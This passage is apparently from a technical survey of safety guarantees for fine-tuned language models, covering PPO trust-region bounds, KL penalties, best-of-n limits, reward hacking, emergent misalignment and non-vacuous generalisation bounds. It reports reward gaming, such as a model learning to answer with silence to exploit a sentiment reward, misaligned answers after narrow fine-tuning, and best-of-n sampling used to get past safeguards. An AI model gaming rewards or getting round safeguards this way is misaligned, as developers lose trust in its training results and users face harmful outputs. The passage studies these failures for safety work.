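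The filter on the maximum also discards long responses more often, because each token is another chance to exceed the limit. If one token in 10,000 exceeds it, independently of the others, the filter keeps 95% of 500-token responses but only 66% of 4,096-token ones. Li and colleagues acknowledge this bias against long reasoning and propose variants that correct for length.

### Guiding a design and certifying a result

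A defender of the theory could reply that the bounds should be judged by whether they help people design better methods, rather than by what they certify. Li and colleagues arrived at their filter by asking which quantity the bounds depend on, and the filter worked. *Simple Policy Optimization* (Xie, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) also starts from a bound, the CPO paper's improvement bound, which includes a penalty based on the average total variation distance between the policies. That distance is half the average amount by which the probability ratios differ from 1, so keeping the ratios near 1 keeps the penalty small. Clipping does this badly, so Xie and colleagues replace it with a squared penalty on the ratio's distance from 1. For a good action, the new objective peaks at the upper limit and falls beyond it, so training pulls back a ratio that overshoots. They report that this keeps the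 ratios in range better than PPO does and produces better-performing agents, especially with large networks.

Theory is useful in this way even when the bound is loose. If every ratio stays within 20% of 1 and the discount factor is 0.99, the penalty in the bound is still up to 1,980 times the largest average advantage in any state, so the bound is useless as a certificate. The algorithm can still outperform PPO, which can be tested by running both.

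A theorem can certify a trained system only if its assumptions hold for that system and its bound is below the tolerance. A safety case can cite the theorem behind an algorithm to explain why the developer chose that algorithm, but the claim that the trained robot's average cost is below 25 needs other evidence, such as measured costs from new episodes.

A more ambitious reply is that PPO has its own guarantee and never needed the trust-region one. Kuba, Schroeder de Witt and Foerster (2022), in *Mirror Learning*, prove that PPO improves with every update and converges to an optimal policy, without requiring small steps. They rewrite PPO's objective as the new policy's average advantage minus a penalty called drift, which is never negative and is zero while the ratios are in range. The old policy scores zero in every state, so the policy that maximises the objective scores at least zero in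 every state. Since drift only subtracts, that policy's average advantage is also at least zero in every state, and by the performance difference identity, the total reward cannot fall.

The argument's weak point is that it assumes each update finds an exact maximum, which requires true advantages and the freedom to set the policy in each state separately. Real PPO takes a limited number of gradient steps on estimated advantages, in a network where changing the policy in one state also changes it in others. Looseness is not the problem, because the argument has no large constants. Kuba and colleagues checked the theory on a five-action game, a five-state game and a five-by-five grid, with one random seed each, and did not test PPO's clipping. The framework does help explain some earlier results, such as the failure of a PPO variant whose penalty jumped up and down between updates, since the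 proof requires a penalty that varies continuously.

If the assumptions held, PPO's reward would never fall. But Ilyas and colleagues found PPO steps that lowered the true reward even with very large samples. Wang and colleagues found that PPO's performance dropped after two million steps on two of the five robots they tested. Even an exact version of PPO would only be guaranteed to increase reward, which limits harm only if the reward accounts for it. In Safety Gym, the reward did not include the costs, and the two algorithms that earned the most reward overall, TRPO and PPO, also had the worst violations.

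## Does staying close to a trusted model limit rare harmful behaviour?

Trust-region methods compare each policy with the one just before it, so after many updates a model can end up far from where it started. Developers who fine-tune language models often add a second comparison, with a fixed reference model, usually the model as it was before reinforcement learning began. Training then maximises the reward minus β × KL(new, reference), where β sets how strongly moving away from the reference is penalised. *Information-Theoretic Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF* (2025) describes such a penalty as widely adopted in RLHF (reinforcement learning from human feedback), where the reward comes from a model trained on people's judgements.

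A safety case might argue from this closeness that the new model rarely does some harmful thing because the reference model rarely does it. Whether this argument holds depends heavily on how one measures closeness.

### What a limit on KL allows

Suppose the reference model gives dangerous dosing advice in one response in a million, so p = 0.000001, and let q be the new model's rate of such advice. Suppose also that the KL divergence between the two models' whole responses is at most K, measured in nats (the unit for natural logarithms).

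Sort all responses into "dangerous" and "not dangerous". The data-processing inequality, which *Entropy methods in combinatorics* (2026) states in general form, implies that sorting both models' responses in the same way cannot increase the KL divergence between them. So the KL divergence between the sorted versions is also at most K:

q × ln(q/p) + (1 − q) × ln((1 − q)/(1 − p)) ≤ K

On the left, the parts that contain only q add up to at least −ln 2, because the entropy of a two-way outcome never exceeds ln 2. The part that contains 1 − p is never negative, so we can drop it. This leaves q × ln(1/p) − ln 2 ≤ K, or

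q ≤ (K + ln 2)/ln(1/p)

For K = 1, the simple formula gives a limit of 12%, and solving the exact inequality gives 9.5%. For K = 10, the exact limit is 76%. Once K reaches 13.8 nats, the bound allows any rate up to 100%. A safer reference model helps little, because the bound depends only on the logarithm of p. If the reference gave dangerous advice once in a billion responses instead of once in a million, the simple formula's limit would fall by only a third.

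KL alone cannot give a tighter limit, because some model reaches this one. Compared with the reference, that model raises the probability of every dangerous response by the same factor and lowers the probability of every other response by another shared factor. Guaranteeing that dangerous advice becomes at most ten times as common would require K to be below about 0.000014.

KL works better for common failures. Doubling a 5% miss rate takes at least 0.02 nats, while doubling a one-in-a-million rate takes only 0.0000004.

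This calculation uses the total KL over a response, so a per-token figure has to be added up over all the tokens first. An average of 0.001 nats per token, one of the thresholds at which Li and colleagues found training stable, comes to 4.1 nats over 4,096 tokens. If a model were 4.1 nats from its reference, the one-in-a-million event could occur in 34% of responses.

### Limiting the largest ratio

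Suppose instead that no response is more than M times as likely under the new model as under the reference. Summing over the dangerous responses gives q ≤ M × p. The table compares two limits of the same number of nats, one on the KL divergence, which is an average log-ratio, and one on the largest log-ratio.

| Limit in nats | Highest q if it applies to the KL divergence | Highest q if it applies to the largest log-ratio |
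|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.16% | 1.01 in a million |
| 0.1 | 1.2% | 1.1 in a million |
| 1 | 9.5% | 2.7 in a million |
| 10 | 76% | 2.2% |

Best-of-n sampling has a built-in ratio limit. The system draws n responses from the reference model and returns the one that a reward model scores highest. It can return a dangerous response only if at least one of the n is dangerous, and the chance of that is at most n × p, where p is the chance that a single reference response is dangerous. If p is one in a million, choosing among 16 samples gives a dangerous response with probability at most 16 in a million, even if the reward model scores dangerous responses highest.

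The same limit follows from a formula in *Theoretical guarantees on the best-of-n alignment policy* (Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues, 2024) for the exact probability that best-of-n returns a given response. That probability is Fⁿ − Gⁿ, where F is the chance that a response sampled from the reference model scores no higher than the given one, and G is the chance that it scores lower. The given response's probability under the reference model is F − G, and since F and G are at most 1, Fⁿ − Gⁿ is at most n times F − G. The formula assumes finitely many responses and no tied scores, but the counting argument above needs neither assumption.

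Beirami and colleagues also prove that ln(n) − (n − 1)/n, commonly claimed to be the exact KL divergence of best-of-n, is only an upper bound. If the reference has two equally likely responses, the true KL never exceeds 0.69, while the formula gives 1.84 for 16 samples and keeps growing with n. In a safety case, this mistake would be a cautious one because it overstates the divergence. But someone who knew only that the KL was at most 1.84 could not rule out a probability of 16.5% for the one-in-a-million event, about 10,000 times the limit from counting samples.

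The 16-fold limit is nearly exact if the reward model always ranks dangerous advice first. If it always ranks dangerous advice last, such advice is chosen only when all 16 samples are dangerous, so the limit is far above the actual risk. The limit is still useful because it is simple and can be applied without knowing which kind of reward model one has.

The guarantee has to match how people use the system, though. An attacker who can try 10,000 times and keep the best result raises a one-in-a-million chance of a harmful reply to about 1%, and Beirami and colleagues note that others have used this method, called best-of-n, to get past models' safeguards. If a system chooses among 16 replies at each of ten turns, a particular ten-turn conversation can become about a trillion times as likely as it would be without that selection. Developers also train models to imitate best-of-n outputs, which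 saves computation but loses the guarantee, because the imitation is only approximate.

KL-penalised training would also limit the ratio if it found the exact optimum. The optimal policy gives each response a probability proportional to its reference probability times e^(reward/β), where β is the weight of the KL penalty. With rewards between 0 and 1, no response becomes more than e^(1/β) times as likely as under the reference model, or about 22,000 times for β = 0.1. Real training does not find the exact optimum, so this limit is not guaranteed to hold for the trained model.

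### A guarantee against copying

A large ratio between a model's probability of producing an output and a trusted model's is acceptable if the trusted model's probability is small enough. *On Provable Copyright Protection for Generative Models* (Vyas, Kakade and Barak, 2023) uses this to limit how often a model reproduces a copyrighted work, by comparing it with a "safe" model trained without that work. A model is k-near access-free if, for every prompt and every protected work, its distance from the corresponding safe model is at most k bits. When distance means the largest log-ratio between the two models' probabilities, the model's chance of producing something substantially similar to the work is at most 2^k times the safe model's chance.

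Suppose the safe model would reproduce a long passage by accident with probability 2^−500. With k = 100, the guarantee allows that probability to increase by a factor of 2^100, so the limit is still 2^−400. But if the safe model gives harmful dosing advice with probability one in a million, the same factor puts the limit above 1, so the guarantee excludes nothing.

To build such a model, Vyas and colleagues split the data so that each protected work appears in only one half, and train a model on each half. They then use these two models to filter the outputs of a third model trained on all the data. They also give a version for average KL, but it relies on the log-ratio staying close to its average, and its limit increases by the probability that this fails. For dangerous advice, that probability would itself have to be below the tolerance.

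The guarantee also applies to only one prompt at a time. *Blameless Users in a Clean Room* (2025) proves that a near access-free model can still enable verbatim copying, and notes that the definition does not cover the combined effect of many prompts. Someone who asks for a novel one sentence at a time could get up to k bits of help with each sentence.

### When training looks for the rare event

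Weak limits matter more because fine-tuning can make rare events more common. A reward model is most likely to be wrong about responses that were rare in its training data, and training pushes the policy towards whatever scores well. Suppose a reward model is correct except on one response in a million, which it wrongly scores as perfect. Its average error is tiny, yet the policy that earns the most reward might give that response every time. *The Perils of Optimizing Learned Reward Functions* (Fluri et al., 2024) proves that for any fixed average error, there are data distributions on which a reward model achieves that error and still leads to a much worse policy than the best available. Similar problems remain with the penalties that RLHF uses.

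*Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) analyses a reward equal to true utility plus an error. If the error is heavy-tailed (very large values are rare, but not exponentially rare), some policies have an arbitrarily high average reward and an arbitrarily small KL divergence from the reference. For example, if the error is 1,000 on one response in a million, a policy that produces such responses 1% of the time raises the average reward by about 10, with a KL divergence of 0.08 nats. A policy can get the same gain by producing responses with larger errors less often, and the divergence shrinks towards zero as those errors grow.

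"Catastrophic" here means that true utility ends up no higher than the reference policy's. Since the KL divergence shrinks to zero, the policy behaves like the reference almost all the time, so the theorem is more about reward gains that don't raise true utility than about frequent harm.

The result also depends on how heavy-tailed the reward model's errors are. The two open reward models that Kwa and colleagues tested looked light-tailed. They also searched directly for high-scoring text, but producing even the best example 1% of the time would require a KL divergence of 13 nats from the trusted model and raise the average reward by less than 0.03. They prove that if errors are light-tailed and independent of utility, weakening the penalty on divergence can raise utility without limit, but they doubt that real errors are independent.

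In *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) propose replacing KL with Rényi divergence, a family of distances with an adjustable order. It approaches KL as the order goes to 1 and the largest log-ratio as the order goes to infinity. At order 2, a limit of 1 nat lets the probability of a one-in-a-million event rise to about 0.13%, compared with 9.5% under the same KL limit. They prove that a Rényi limit bounds the average reward for a class of heavy-tailed rewards where a KL limit can fail to do so. In their experiments, higher orders also brought the proxy reward closer to a more trusted "gold" reward.

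Best-of-n also stays under control in that analysis, but its ratio limit does not ensure that it chooses well. *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?* (2025) constructs problems where the shortfall from the best policy grows at least in proportion to the reward model's error times the square root of the number of samples. A KL penalty can also perform worse than methods that do not try to keep the model close to a trusted one. *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) steers training towards regions where the reward model is more accurate, which worked better than a KL penalty across several experiments with language models.

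### Small differences over many steps

*Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, 2024) gives an example from simulated diabetes care. The proxy reward favours spending less on insulin, so the trained policy gives slightly less of it at each step. Its choices in any one state look much like the reference policy's, but glucose levels drift far outside the healthy range. Small divergences also add up in the rare-event calculation, where 1,000 steps at 0.01 nats each total 10 nats.

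They therefore measure distance over the states and actions that each policy visits, using the χ² divergence. This is the average ratio between the new and reference probabilities, weighted by the new policy, minus 1. If the proxy and true rewards have correlation r under the reference policy, then, with each gain measured in standard deviations:

true gain ≥ (1/r) × (proxy gain − √((1 − r²) × χ²))

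With r = 0.8 and χ² = 1, the proxy has to improve by more than 0.6 standard deviations before the theorem guarantees any improvement in the true reward. Laidlaw and colleagues also prove that almost no penalty based only on action distributions can give such a guarantee.

In the glucose simulation, the reference policy's true reward was −72.6 (in thousands). Training on the proxy without a penalty lowered it to −599. The usual KL penalty on actions prevented this drop but gave no improvement over the reference (−73.4), while the χ² penalty on visited states and actions raised the reward to −47.6. These figures use the penalty strength that gave each method the highest true reward, which a developer usually cannot measure.

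For a chatbot that gives one response to one prompt, the two ways of measuring distance are the same. Laidlaw and colleagues expect them to differ for agents that hold long conversations or use tools.

### When the reference is an imitation

The reference model is often an imitation of something more trustworthy, such as the people whose text it learned to predict. *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* (Cohen, Bengio and colleagues, 2024) shows that a model can stay close to the imitation without staying close to the original. Suppose a nurse never recommends a certain overdose, but a model trained to imitate the nurse recommends it once in 200 cases because it has too little data to rule it out. A fine-tuned model that behaves exactly like the imitator has a KL divergence of zero from the imitator but an infinite KL divergence from the nurse.

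Their main theorem concerns an idealised imitator that gives some weight to every hypothesis its data have not ruled out, with more weight on simpler ones. One such hypothesis is that the people it imitates behave as usual until some unprecedented event, and from then on do whatever maximises reward. Past data cannot count against it. Fine-tuning can produce this behaviour with a one-time increase in KL divergence of roughly the number of extra bits needed to describe the event and the switch. That increase grows extremely slowly with more training data.

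No real language model is such an imitator, so Cohen and colleagues looked for the same pattern in practice. They fine-tuned Mixtral-8x7B to play a teacher in a chat and rewarded it for positive sentiment in the student's replies. The KL divergence over the whole 256-token episode could not exceed a fixed budget. With a budget of 20 nats, the teacher learned to say nothing, since the student then also said nothing and an empty reply scored a neutral 0.5. With 10 nats, it did this less reliably. It used most of the budget early, to start the silence, and continuing it then added little divergence. GPT-3.5-turbo, acting as judge, preferred the original model in 89% of comparisons with the 20-nat version and 85% with the 10-nat version.

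Ten nats over 256 tokens corresponds to a factor of about 22,000 in probability (e^10), although the average of about 0.04 nats per token sounds harmless. Cohen and colleagues doubt that even one in 22,000 real conversations has a teacher who repeatedly answers a student with silence.

One proposed remedy is an imitator that gives each action the lowest probability that any still-plausible hypothesis gives it. With the remaining probability, it asks a person for help. With high probability, a policy close to this imitator is at least as close to the person being imitated. Nobody has a practical way to build such an imitator for a large language model.

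### KL penalties against emergent misalignment

Emergent misalignment is broad bad behaviour that appears after fine-tuning on a narrow task. For example, a model trained to write insecure code may suggest self-harm in answer to everyday questions. Kaczér, Jørgenvåg and colleagues (2025), in *In-Training Defenses against Emergent Misalignment in Language Models*, fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on four harmful datasets, with and without a KL penalty for diverging from the original model. The table shows the share of misaligned answers to general questions.

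| Harmful training data | Original model | Fine-tuned, no penalty | Fine-tuned, KL penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Insecure code | 0.08% | 4.01% | 0.38% |
| Legal advice | 0.08% | 25.29% | 2.21% |
| Medical advice | 0.08% | 19.75% | 1.58% |
| Security advice | 0.08% | 26.25% | 2.04% |

The penalty removed at least 90% of the misaligned answers in every case, which is a good result for a simple method, but the remaining rates are roughly 5 to 28 times the original model's. These multiples are imprecise because each score comes from a single run and 0.08% is very low. A rise from 0.08% to 2.21% needs a KL divergence of only about 0.05 nats per response, so even a very strict KL limit would have allowed it.

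No theorem covers the answers to the general questions, because Kaczér and colleagues computed the KL divergence on the fine-tuning data, which did not include those questions. The protection they found is an experimental result about how training generalises. Azarbal, Clarke and colleagues instead applied a KL penalty on separate alignment data and found that it beat more sophisticated methods, though with some loss of capability.

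The penalty can also block learning that developers want. In Kaczér and colleagues' tests, a model trained with the KL penalty scored at most 1% on arithmetic with swapped operator symbols, compared with 30% to 38% after ordinary fine-tuning, although it did learn to answer questions in Faroese. They also warn that misalignment comes back after a little training without the penalty. They got the best overall results by mixing selected examples of good behaviour into the training data.

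Measurements of misalignment are somewhat unstable. *An Emergent Mirage* (2026) found that apparent recovery from emergent misalignment depended largely on the lengths of the training responses, and *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) reports that scores for the same outputs change substantially with the judge or threshold used. A safety case that relied on a measured rate of 2% would therefore have to justify its choice of judge as well as its claims about the model.

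### The reference model's own failures

Every limit in this section depends on p, the reference model's failure rate. If the reference gives dangerous advice once in a thousand responses instead of once in a million, best-of-16 allows a failure rate of up to 1.6%, and a KL limit of 1 nat allows up to 22%. A new model at distance zero has the same failure rate as the reference. An average p can also hide a prompt on which the reference always fails, and staying close to the reference gives no protection there.

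Quantilisation picks at random from the best-scoring share of a trusted distribution. Picking from the top sixteenth has the same 16-fold limit as best-of-16. *Embedded Agency* (2019) asks where trusted distributions come from and how anyone would estimate their expected error. Testing can estimate this error, within the limits of any finite test.

If p is known to be low enough, a ratio limit can extend that evidence to a new model. Suppose the pharmacy tolerates missing up to 10% of urgent messages and has shown that its old model misses fewer than 5%. If a new model is never more than twice as likely as the old one to give any particular answer, it will miss fewer than 10%, provided the messages come from the same source.

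*Conformal Policy Control* (Prinster, Fannjiang and colleagues, 2026) describes a way to choose the cap on the ratio from data. The method reweights recorded cases from a safe policy to estimate the harm rate at each possible cap. It starts with the most cautious cap and raises it for as long as the estimate plus a safety margin stays within the tolerance. The system enforces the cap by rejecting some of the new policy's proposals. In a molecule-design task, moderate caps improved the results because the system wasted fewer trials on infeasible designs. The method requires a safe policy whose own risk is within the tolerance and an environment that stays the same. The safety margin allows for the next, unseen case being a failure, so a one-in-a-million tolerance would require roughly a million recorded cases.

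*Consensus Sampling for Safer Generative AI* (Kalai, Kalai and Zamir, 2025) describes an algorithm that combines several models without needing to know which to trust. It draws a response from one of the models at random, and is less likely to accept it if some of the others assign it a low probability. After R rejections it gives no answer. The chance of a harmful output is at most R times the average risk of the safest s models, for any s chosen in advance. For example, with R = 20 and s = 3, if three of five models give dangerous advice once in a million responses, the combined system does so at most 20 times in a million, whatever the other two do. However, even harmless language models often assign high probability to such different responses that the algorithm might rarely answer, and if all five models share a flaw, the combined system can have it too.

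## How did generalisation bounds for neural networks become non-vacuous?

A generalisation bound is an upper limit on a model's error on new data, computed from its error on a sample, usually its training data. Unlike trust-region bounds and ratio limits, it does not describe the model relative to an older one. Until about 2017, these bounds were vacuous for neural networks of practical size. By 2026, researchers had non-vacuous bounds for language models with billions of parameters, some within about ten percentage points of measured accuracy. Most of the improvement came from compressing models until a short description could specify them, so the bounds apply to the compressed versions.

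### Networks that can fit random labels

A network that does well on its training data may have learned a real pattern, or may be flexible enough to fit anything. Classical theory therefore measures flexibility. The VC dimension (after Vapnik and Chervonenkis) is the largest number of examples that a type of model can label in every possible way. Rademacher complexity measures how closely the best-fitting model of that type matches random labels. The more flexible the type of model, the larger the gap between sample error and true error can be.

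In *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization* (2016), Zhang, Bengio and colleagues tested how flexible real networks are. They trained an image classifier with 1.6 million parameters on CIFAR-10, a set of 50,000 training images in ten classes. The classifier reached 100% accuracy on the training images and about 86% on new ones. They then replaced every training label with a random one and trained again with the same settings. The network again reached 100% on the training images but scored 9.8% on new ones, about what guessing would give. On ImageNet, a much larger dataset, a network fitted 95% of about a million random labels.

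A bound that depends only on the type of network and the number of images has the same value whether the CIFAR-10 labels are real or random. The true gap was about 90 percentage points with random labels and 14 with real ones, so a valid bound of this kind must be at least about 90 points in both cases.

Neural networks can generalise well without explicit regularisation (techniques that discourage complicated solutions). The 86% came from a run without it, and adding two common forms raised the figure only to 89%. *Benign interpolation and Occam's razor* (2026) concludes that the learning algorithm generalises well even though it does not have a simple model class. A useful bound therefore has to depend on what a network learned from its data, not only on what it could have learned.

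### Can uniform convergence explain generalisation?

Many researchers responded with bounds based on properties of the trained weights, such as their distance from their starting values. These bounds still relied on uniform convergence, which limits the largest gap between sample error and true error across a set of models. Nagarajan and Kolter (2019) raised two problems with this approach in *Uniform convergence may be unable to explain generalization in deep learning*.

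Their experiments showed that some of the bounds get worse with more data. They trained a five-layer network on handwritten digits, updating it after every example. Test error fell in proportion to the number of training examples to the power −0.43, while the bounds grew at least as fast as that number to the power 0.68. At those rates, ten times as much data cuts the error by a factor of 2.7 and multiplies the bound by at least 4.8. The problem was less severe when each update used a larger batch of examples.

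They also proved that uniform convergence fails completely in three constructed settings, one with a linear classifier and two with very wide networks. In each, training produces models with a true error of at most some small ε. Even when uniform convergence is applied only to these models, its bound on the gap between training and true error is at least 1 − ε. This is because a model can be right almost everywhere and still misclassify nearly every point in some other sample that looks as ordinary as the training sample, and the bound has to hold for that model on that sample too.

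The "may" in the title is appropriate because the proof covers only those three settings, and Nagarajan and Kolter acknowledge that uniform convergence might still work for training with explicit regularisation. They also wanted an explanation of generalisation, which should correctly describe the effects of network size, data and label noise. A safety case doesn't need an explanation if it has a valid numerical bound for the right model. However, Nagarajan and Kolter noted that the bounds with small values applied only to compressed, randomised or otherwise modified networks.

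### A bound from the length of a description

Compression bounds start from Hoeffding's inequality. If someone chooses a model before seeing n independent examples, the chance that its true error exceeds its sample error by t or more is at most e^(−2nt²). Training breaks this condition because the model is chosen using the examples, so its sample error may be low only by chance.

The remedy is to make the guarantee hold for every possible model at once. Before seeing the data, fix a code that describes each model by a string of bits, such that no description is the beginning of another. If model h takes C(h) bits, the sum of 2^−C(h) over all models is then at most 1. Now allow each model a failure probability of δ × 2^−C(h). By the union bound (the chance that at least one of several events happens is at most the sum of their chances), the probability that the guarantee fails for any model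 is at most δ. Setting e^(−2nt²) equal to δ × 2^−C and solving for t gives:

true error ≤ sample error + √((C ln 2 + ln(1/δ))/(2n))

It doesn't matter how training found the model, since the guarantee covers all of them.

Suppose the pharmacy chain freezes a language model and tunes ten 8-bit settings on 792 labelled messages. Then C is 80, and at 95% confidence the bound is 19 percentage points above the sample error. If the chain instead tunes 100,000 such settings on 300,000 messages, C is 800,000 and the bound is 96 points above the sample error. With a sample error of 3%, the chain would have a non-vacuous but useless upper bound of 99% on the true error.

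The term that the bound adds to the sample error depends on the number of bits per example. The small model uses 0.1 and the large one 2.7, and the bound is vacuous above about 2.9 whatever the sample error. Reducing the added term to one percentage point takes about 3,500 examples per bit. The CIFAR-10 network, stored at 32 bits per parameter, uses more than 1,000 bits per image, so the bound on its error rate would be about 1,900%.

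### PAC-Bayes, the general form

A PAC-Bayes bound (PAC stands for "probably approximately correct") replaces the code with a prior P, a probability distribution over models that one fixes before seeing the data. Training then produces a second distribution Q, and the system draws a model from Q at random for each prediction. Madras, Safyan and Zhang (2025), in *Prompts Generalize with Low Data*, give the standard form:

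average true error ≤ average sample error + √((KL(Q, P) + ln(n/δ))/(2n))

If Q puts all its weight on one model h, the KL divergence is ln(1/P(h)). With P(h) = 2^−C, this is C ln 2, which gives the compression bound again apart from a small logarithmic term. Spreading Q over several models can lower the bound. If 1,024 models each take 80 bits to describe and all do equally well, choosing among them uniformly at random gives a KL divergence of only 70 bits, because the 10 bits that would identify one of them are unnecessary.

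Madras and colleagues applied a bound of this family to prompts for a frozen model that detects hate speech. Their prior was the probability a language model assigns to each prompt. The prompt "Is this hate speech?" takes about 25 bits to encode under this prior. With 160 examples, the bound limited its error to 46.8% with 90% confidence, while its measured error on test data was 11.2%. A longer prompt, tuned for accuracy alone, takes about 120 bits, and its bound with the same number of examples was 95%. The bound applies to the exact prompt a user would run, but 46.8% is only slightly below the 50% error expected from random guessing.

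### From image classifiers to language models

In 2017, Dziugaite and Roy computed the first well-known non-vacuous bounds for deep networks with many more parameters than training examples. Their bounds covered stochastic networks, which draw their weights at random, rather than the fixed networks that ordinary training produces. In 2018, Zhou and colleagues used compression to obtain non-vacuous bounds at ImageNet scale, and in 2022 Lotfi and colleagues tightened the bounds for image classifiers. Their method sets a network's weights to its random starting weights plus a fixed random projection of a much shorter list of numbers. A seed can regenerate the starting weights and the projection, so only the short list needs to be described. These bounds limit the error rate on images, but they apply to classifiers that researchers had trained in a heavily altered way to get a good bound.

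Language models posed two further problems. Developers usually score them by log loss, the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to each actual next token. This loss has no upper limit, but Hoeffding's inequality requires one. The inequality also requires independent samples, and tokens in the same document depend on each other.

In *Non-Vacuous Generalization Bounds for Large Language Models*, Lotfi, Finzi and colleagues (2023) dealt with the first problem by mixing the model's predictions with a small share of uniform guessing. With a 10% share and a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens, the loss on a token cannot exceed about 19 bits. For the second problem, they counted each whole document as one example. This left far fewer examples than tokens, so they had to compress the model extremely hard. Their method, SubLoRA, combines the short list of numbers from the image work with LoRA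 (low-rank adaptation), which writes the change to each large weight matrix as a product of two thin ones.

Lotfi and colleagues obtained non-vacuous bounds for language models with up to 849 million parameters, both on log loss and on how often the model's top guess for the next token is wrong. These bounds show that a language model can provably learn something that carries over to new documents, but the certified models wrote ungrammatical text and were not good enough to be useful.

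### Counting tokens instead of documents

*Unlocking Tokens as Data Points for Generalization Bounds on Larger Language Models* (Lotfi, Kuang and colleagues, 2024) derived bounds that treat each token as a data point. The proof uses the difference between the model's expected loss on each token, given the preceding text, and its actual loss. Conditional on that text, the difference averages zero, however strongly the tokens depend on each other. Azuma's inequality bounds the average of such differences, as Hoeffding's does for independent examples, so n becomes the number of tokens. The datasets had 9 billion and 1.2 trillion tokens.

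With that much data, rounding each weight of an ordinary trained model to a few bits compressed the model enough to give a non-vacuous bound. The table gives bounds for publicly available LLaMA2 models at 2 bits per weight.

| Model | Bound on log loss, bits per token | Bound on top-guess error |
|---|---|---|
| LLaMA2-7B | 4.28 | 47.5% |
| LLaMA2-13B | 4.51 | 47.9% |
| LLaMA2-70B | 6.39 | 58.3% |
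| Random guessing | 14.97 | 99.99% |

People use these models, which write fluent text. The largest has the worst bound because it has the longest description. By the compression formula, its 140 billion bits, spread over 1.2 trillion tokens, add about 20 percentage points to the error bound, whereas the 7-billion-parameter model's 14 billion bits add about 6.

The improvement came with a change in what the bound covers. It limits the average loss when the contexts are those in the training data and only the next token is redrawn. It does not cover new contexts, which make up most of a deployed model's input. Lotfi and colleagues argue that this average loss is still informative, because many different tokens could follow most contexts. They also estimated it for GPT-2 models of different sizes and found a 97.9% correlation with accuracy on other tasks. But GPT-2 came in only four sizes,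 and larger models tend to do better on both measures, so a high correlation was likely anyway.

### Bounds that improve with size

If larger models have worse bounds, the theory predicts the opposite of what developers see. In *Compute-Optimal LLMs Provably Generalize Better with Scale*, Finzi, Kapoor and colleagues (2025) studied models trained on about 20 tokens per parameter, roughly the best ratio for a fixed amount of computing power. They used an inequality that accounts for how much the loss varies from token to token. Let c be the description length per training token, in nats, and V the number of tokens in the vocabulary. The largest term in their bound is c × ln V, which is much smaller when c is small than the older bound's largest term, which was proportional to √c × ln V.

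In their typical example, with 3 bits per parameter and a vocabulary of 50,000, c is about 1/9. The bound is then about 3.8 nats per token, which is 1.8 above the training loss of about 2. A loss of 2 nats is like choosing among 7 equally likely tokens, and 3.8 nats is like choosing among 45. Uniform guessing over the whole vocabulary has a loss of about 11 nats.

Finzi and colleagues evaluated the bound on Pythia, a family of open models, after rounding the weights to 4 bits. They excluded the largest model, with 12 billion parameters, because the rounding failed on it. Among the rest, the bound fell as model size increased. At a fixed number of bits per parameter, the two largest terms in the generalisation gap do not change with model size, so most of the improvement came from lower training loss. Like the LLaMA2 bound, this one covers only contexts from the training data.

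Shrinking those terms requires a description of the model that grows more slowly than its number of parameters. *Requential Coding* (Qiu, Finzi and colleagues, July 2026) provides one that describes how to retrain the model instead of listing its weights. A student model generates many candidate batches of text from a shared random seed. A teacher model, trained on real data, selects one so that the selected batch is distributed like the teacher's own text. The student trains on that batch, and the process repeats. Anyone with the seed and the list of selections can rebuild the student exactly, without the teacher.

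Selecting one of a million candidates takes 20 bits, however long the text is. On average, each selection takes roughly as many bits as the KL divergence from teacher to student, so the description is short if the two stay close. For compute-optimal language models, the description took about 1 bit per parameter, and fewer bits per parameter as models grew. For character-level models trained on 2 billion characters of web text, the bound improved from 1.51 to 1.38 nats per character as model size grew from 1.7 million to 247 million parameters, compared with 4.56 for uniform guessing.

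Searching for the selections would take time exponential in the KL divergence, so Qiu and colleagues instead sampled directly from the teacher and calculated how long the code would be. This is legitimate because the theorem requires only that the code exists, and they estimate that the actual length would be within about 1% of the calculated one. The guarantee applies only to the student, so a developer who deployed the teacher, the model trained on real data, would have no guarantee.

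### Certifying a fine-tuned model's accuracy

Log loss is an indirect measure of what a language model can do. *Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (Zhu, Alur and Kang, 2026) instead bounds the share of tasks that a model gets right. In this kind of reinforcement learning, a program checks each answer, for example by running unit tests on generated code.

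A union bound is hard to apply here because the model samples its answers at random. The bound requires evaluating every possible model on the same data, but each model produces its own distribution of answers. The Gumbel-max trick moves the randomness out of the model. At each step, it draws one random number per token from a fixed Gumbel distribution, adds it to the logarithm of that token's probability, and outputs the token with the highest total. This selects each token with exactly its original probability.

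Suppose a model gives "urgent" a probability of 0.9 and "routine" 0.1, and the random numbers are 0.2 and 1.9. The totals are 0.09 and −0.40, so the answer is "urgent". An updated model with probabilities of 0.8 and 0.2 gets totals of −0.02 and 0.29 from the same numbers, so its answer is "routine". Once the prompt and the random numbers are given, each model has a single definite answer. One can therefore treat the random numbers as part of the data and apply the compression argument as before. For m training prompts with k sampled answers each, the result is:

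true accuracy ≥ measured accuracy − (1 + 1/√k) × √((C ln 2 + 2 ln C + ln(2/δ))/(2m))

C counts only the bits in the fine-tuning update, because everyone already has the base model, Qwen3.5-4B. Zhu and colleagues first trained a teacher in the ordinary way, then trained a student to imitate it while adjusting only 16 numbers at each of 249 places in the network. They rounded each of these 3,984 numbers to one of five levels, and added 4 bits to C because they had tried ten different numbers of levels. The update takes up less than a kilobyte, and on average it was 14,796 times more compressible than the teacher's.

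The last column of the table comes from putting their figures into the theorem at 95% confidence. It includes 2.2 points to account for measuring accuracy on a random sample of 4,096 prompts instead of all of them.

| Task | Training prompts | Bits in the update | Gap between measured accuracy and bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 456,285 | 7,726 | 11 points |
| Programming | 504,885 | 3,426 | 8 points |
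| General knowledge | 438,908 | 3,710 | 8 points |
| Database queries | 2,544,390 | 7,987 | 6 points |

This agrees with the reported 6 to 11 points. The bounds were also 9 to 51 points above the base model's accuracy, so training provably taught the model something that applies to new problems from the same source. The students kept 84% to 97% of their teachers' accuracy, so they were far more useful than the 2023 models, which produced ungrammatical text. An ordinary LoRA update to the same base model gave a vacuous bound however coarsely it was rounded.

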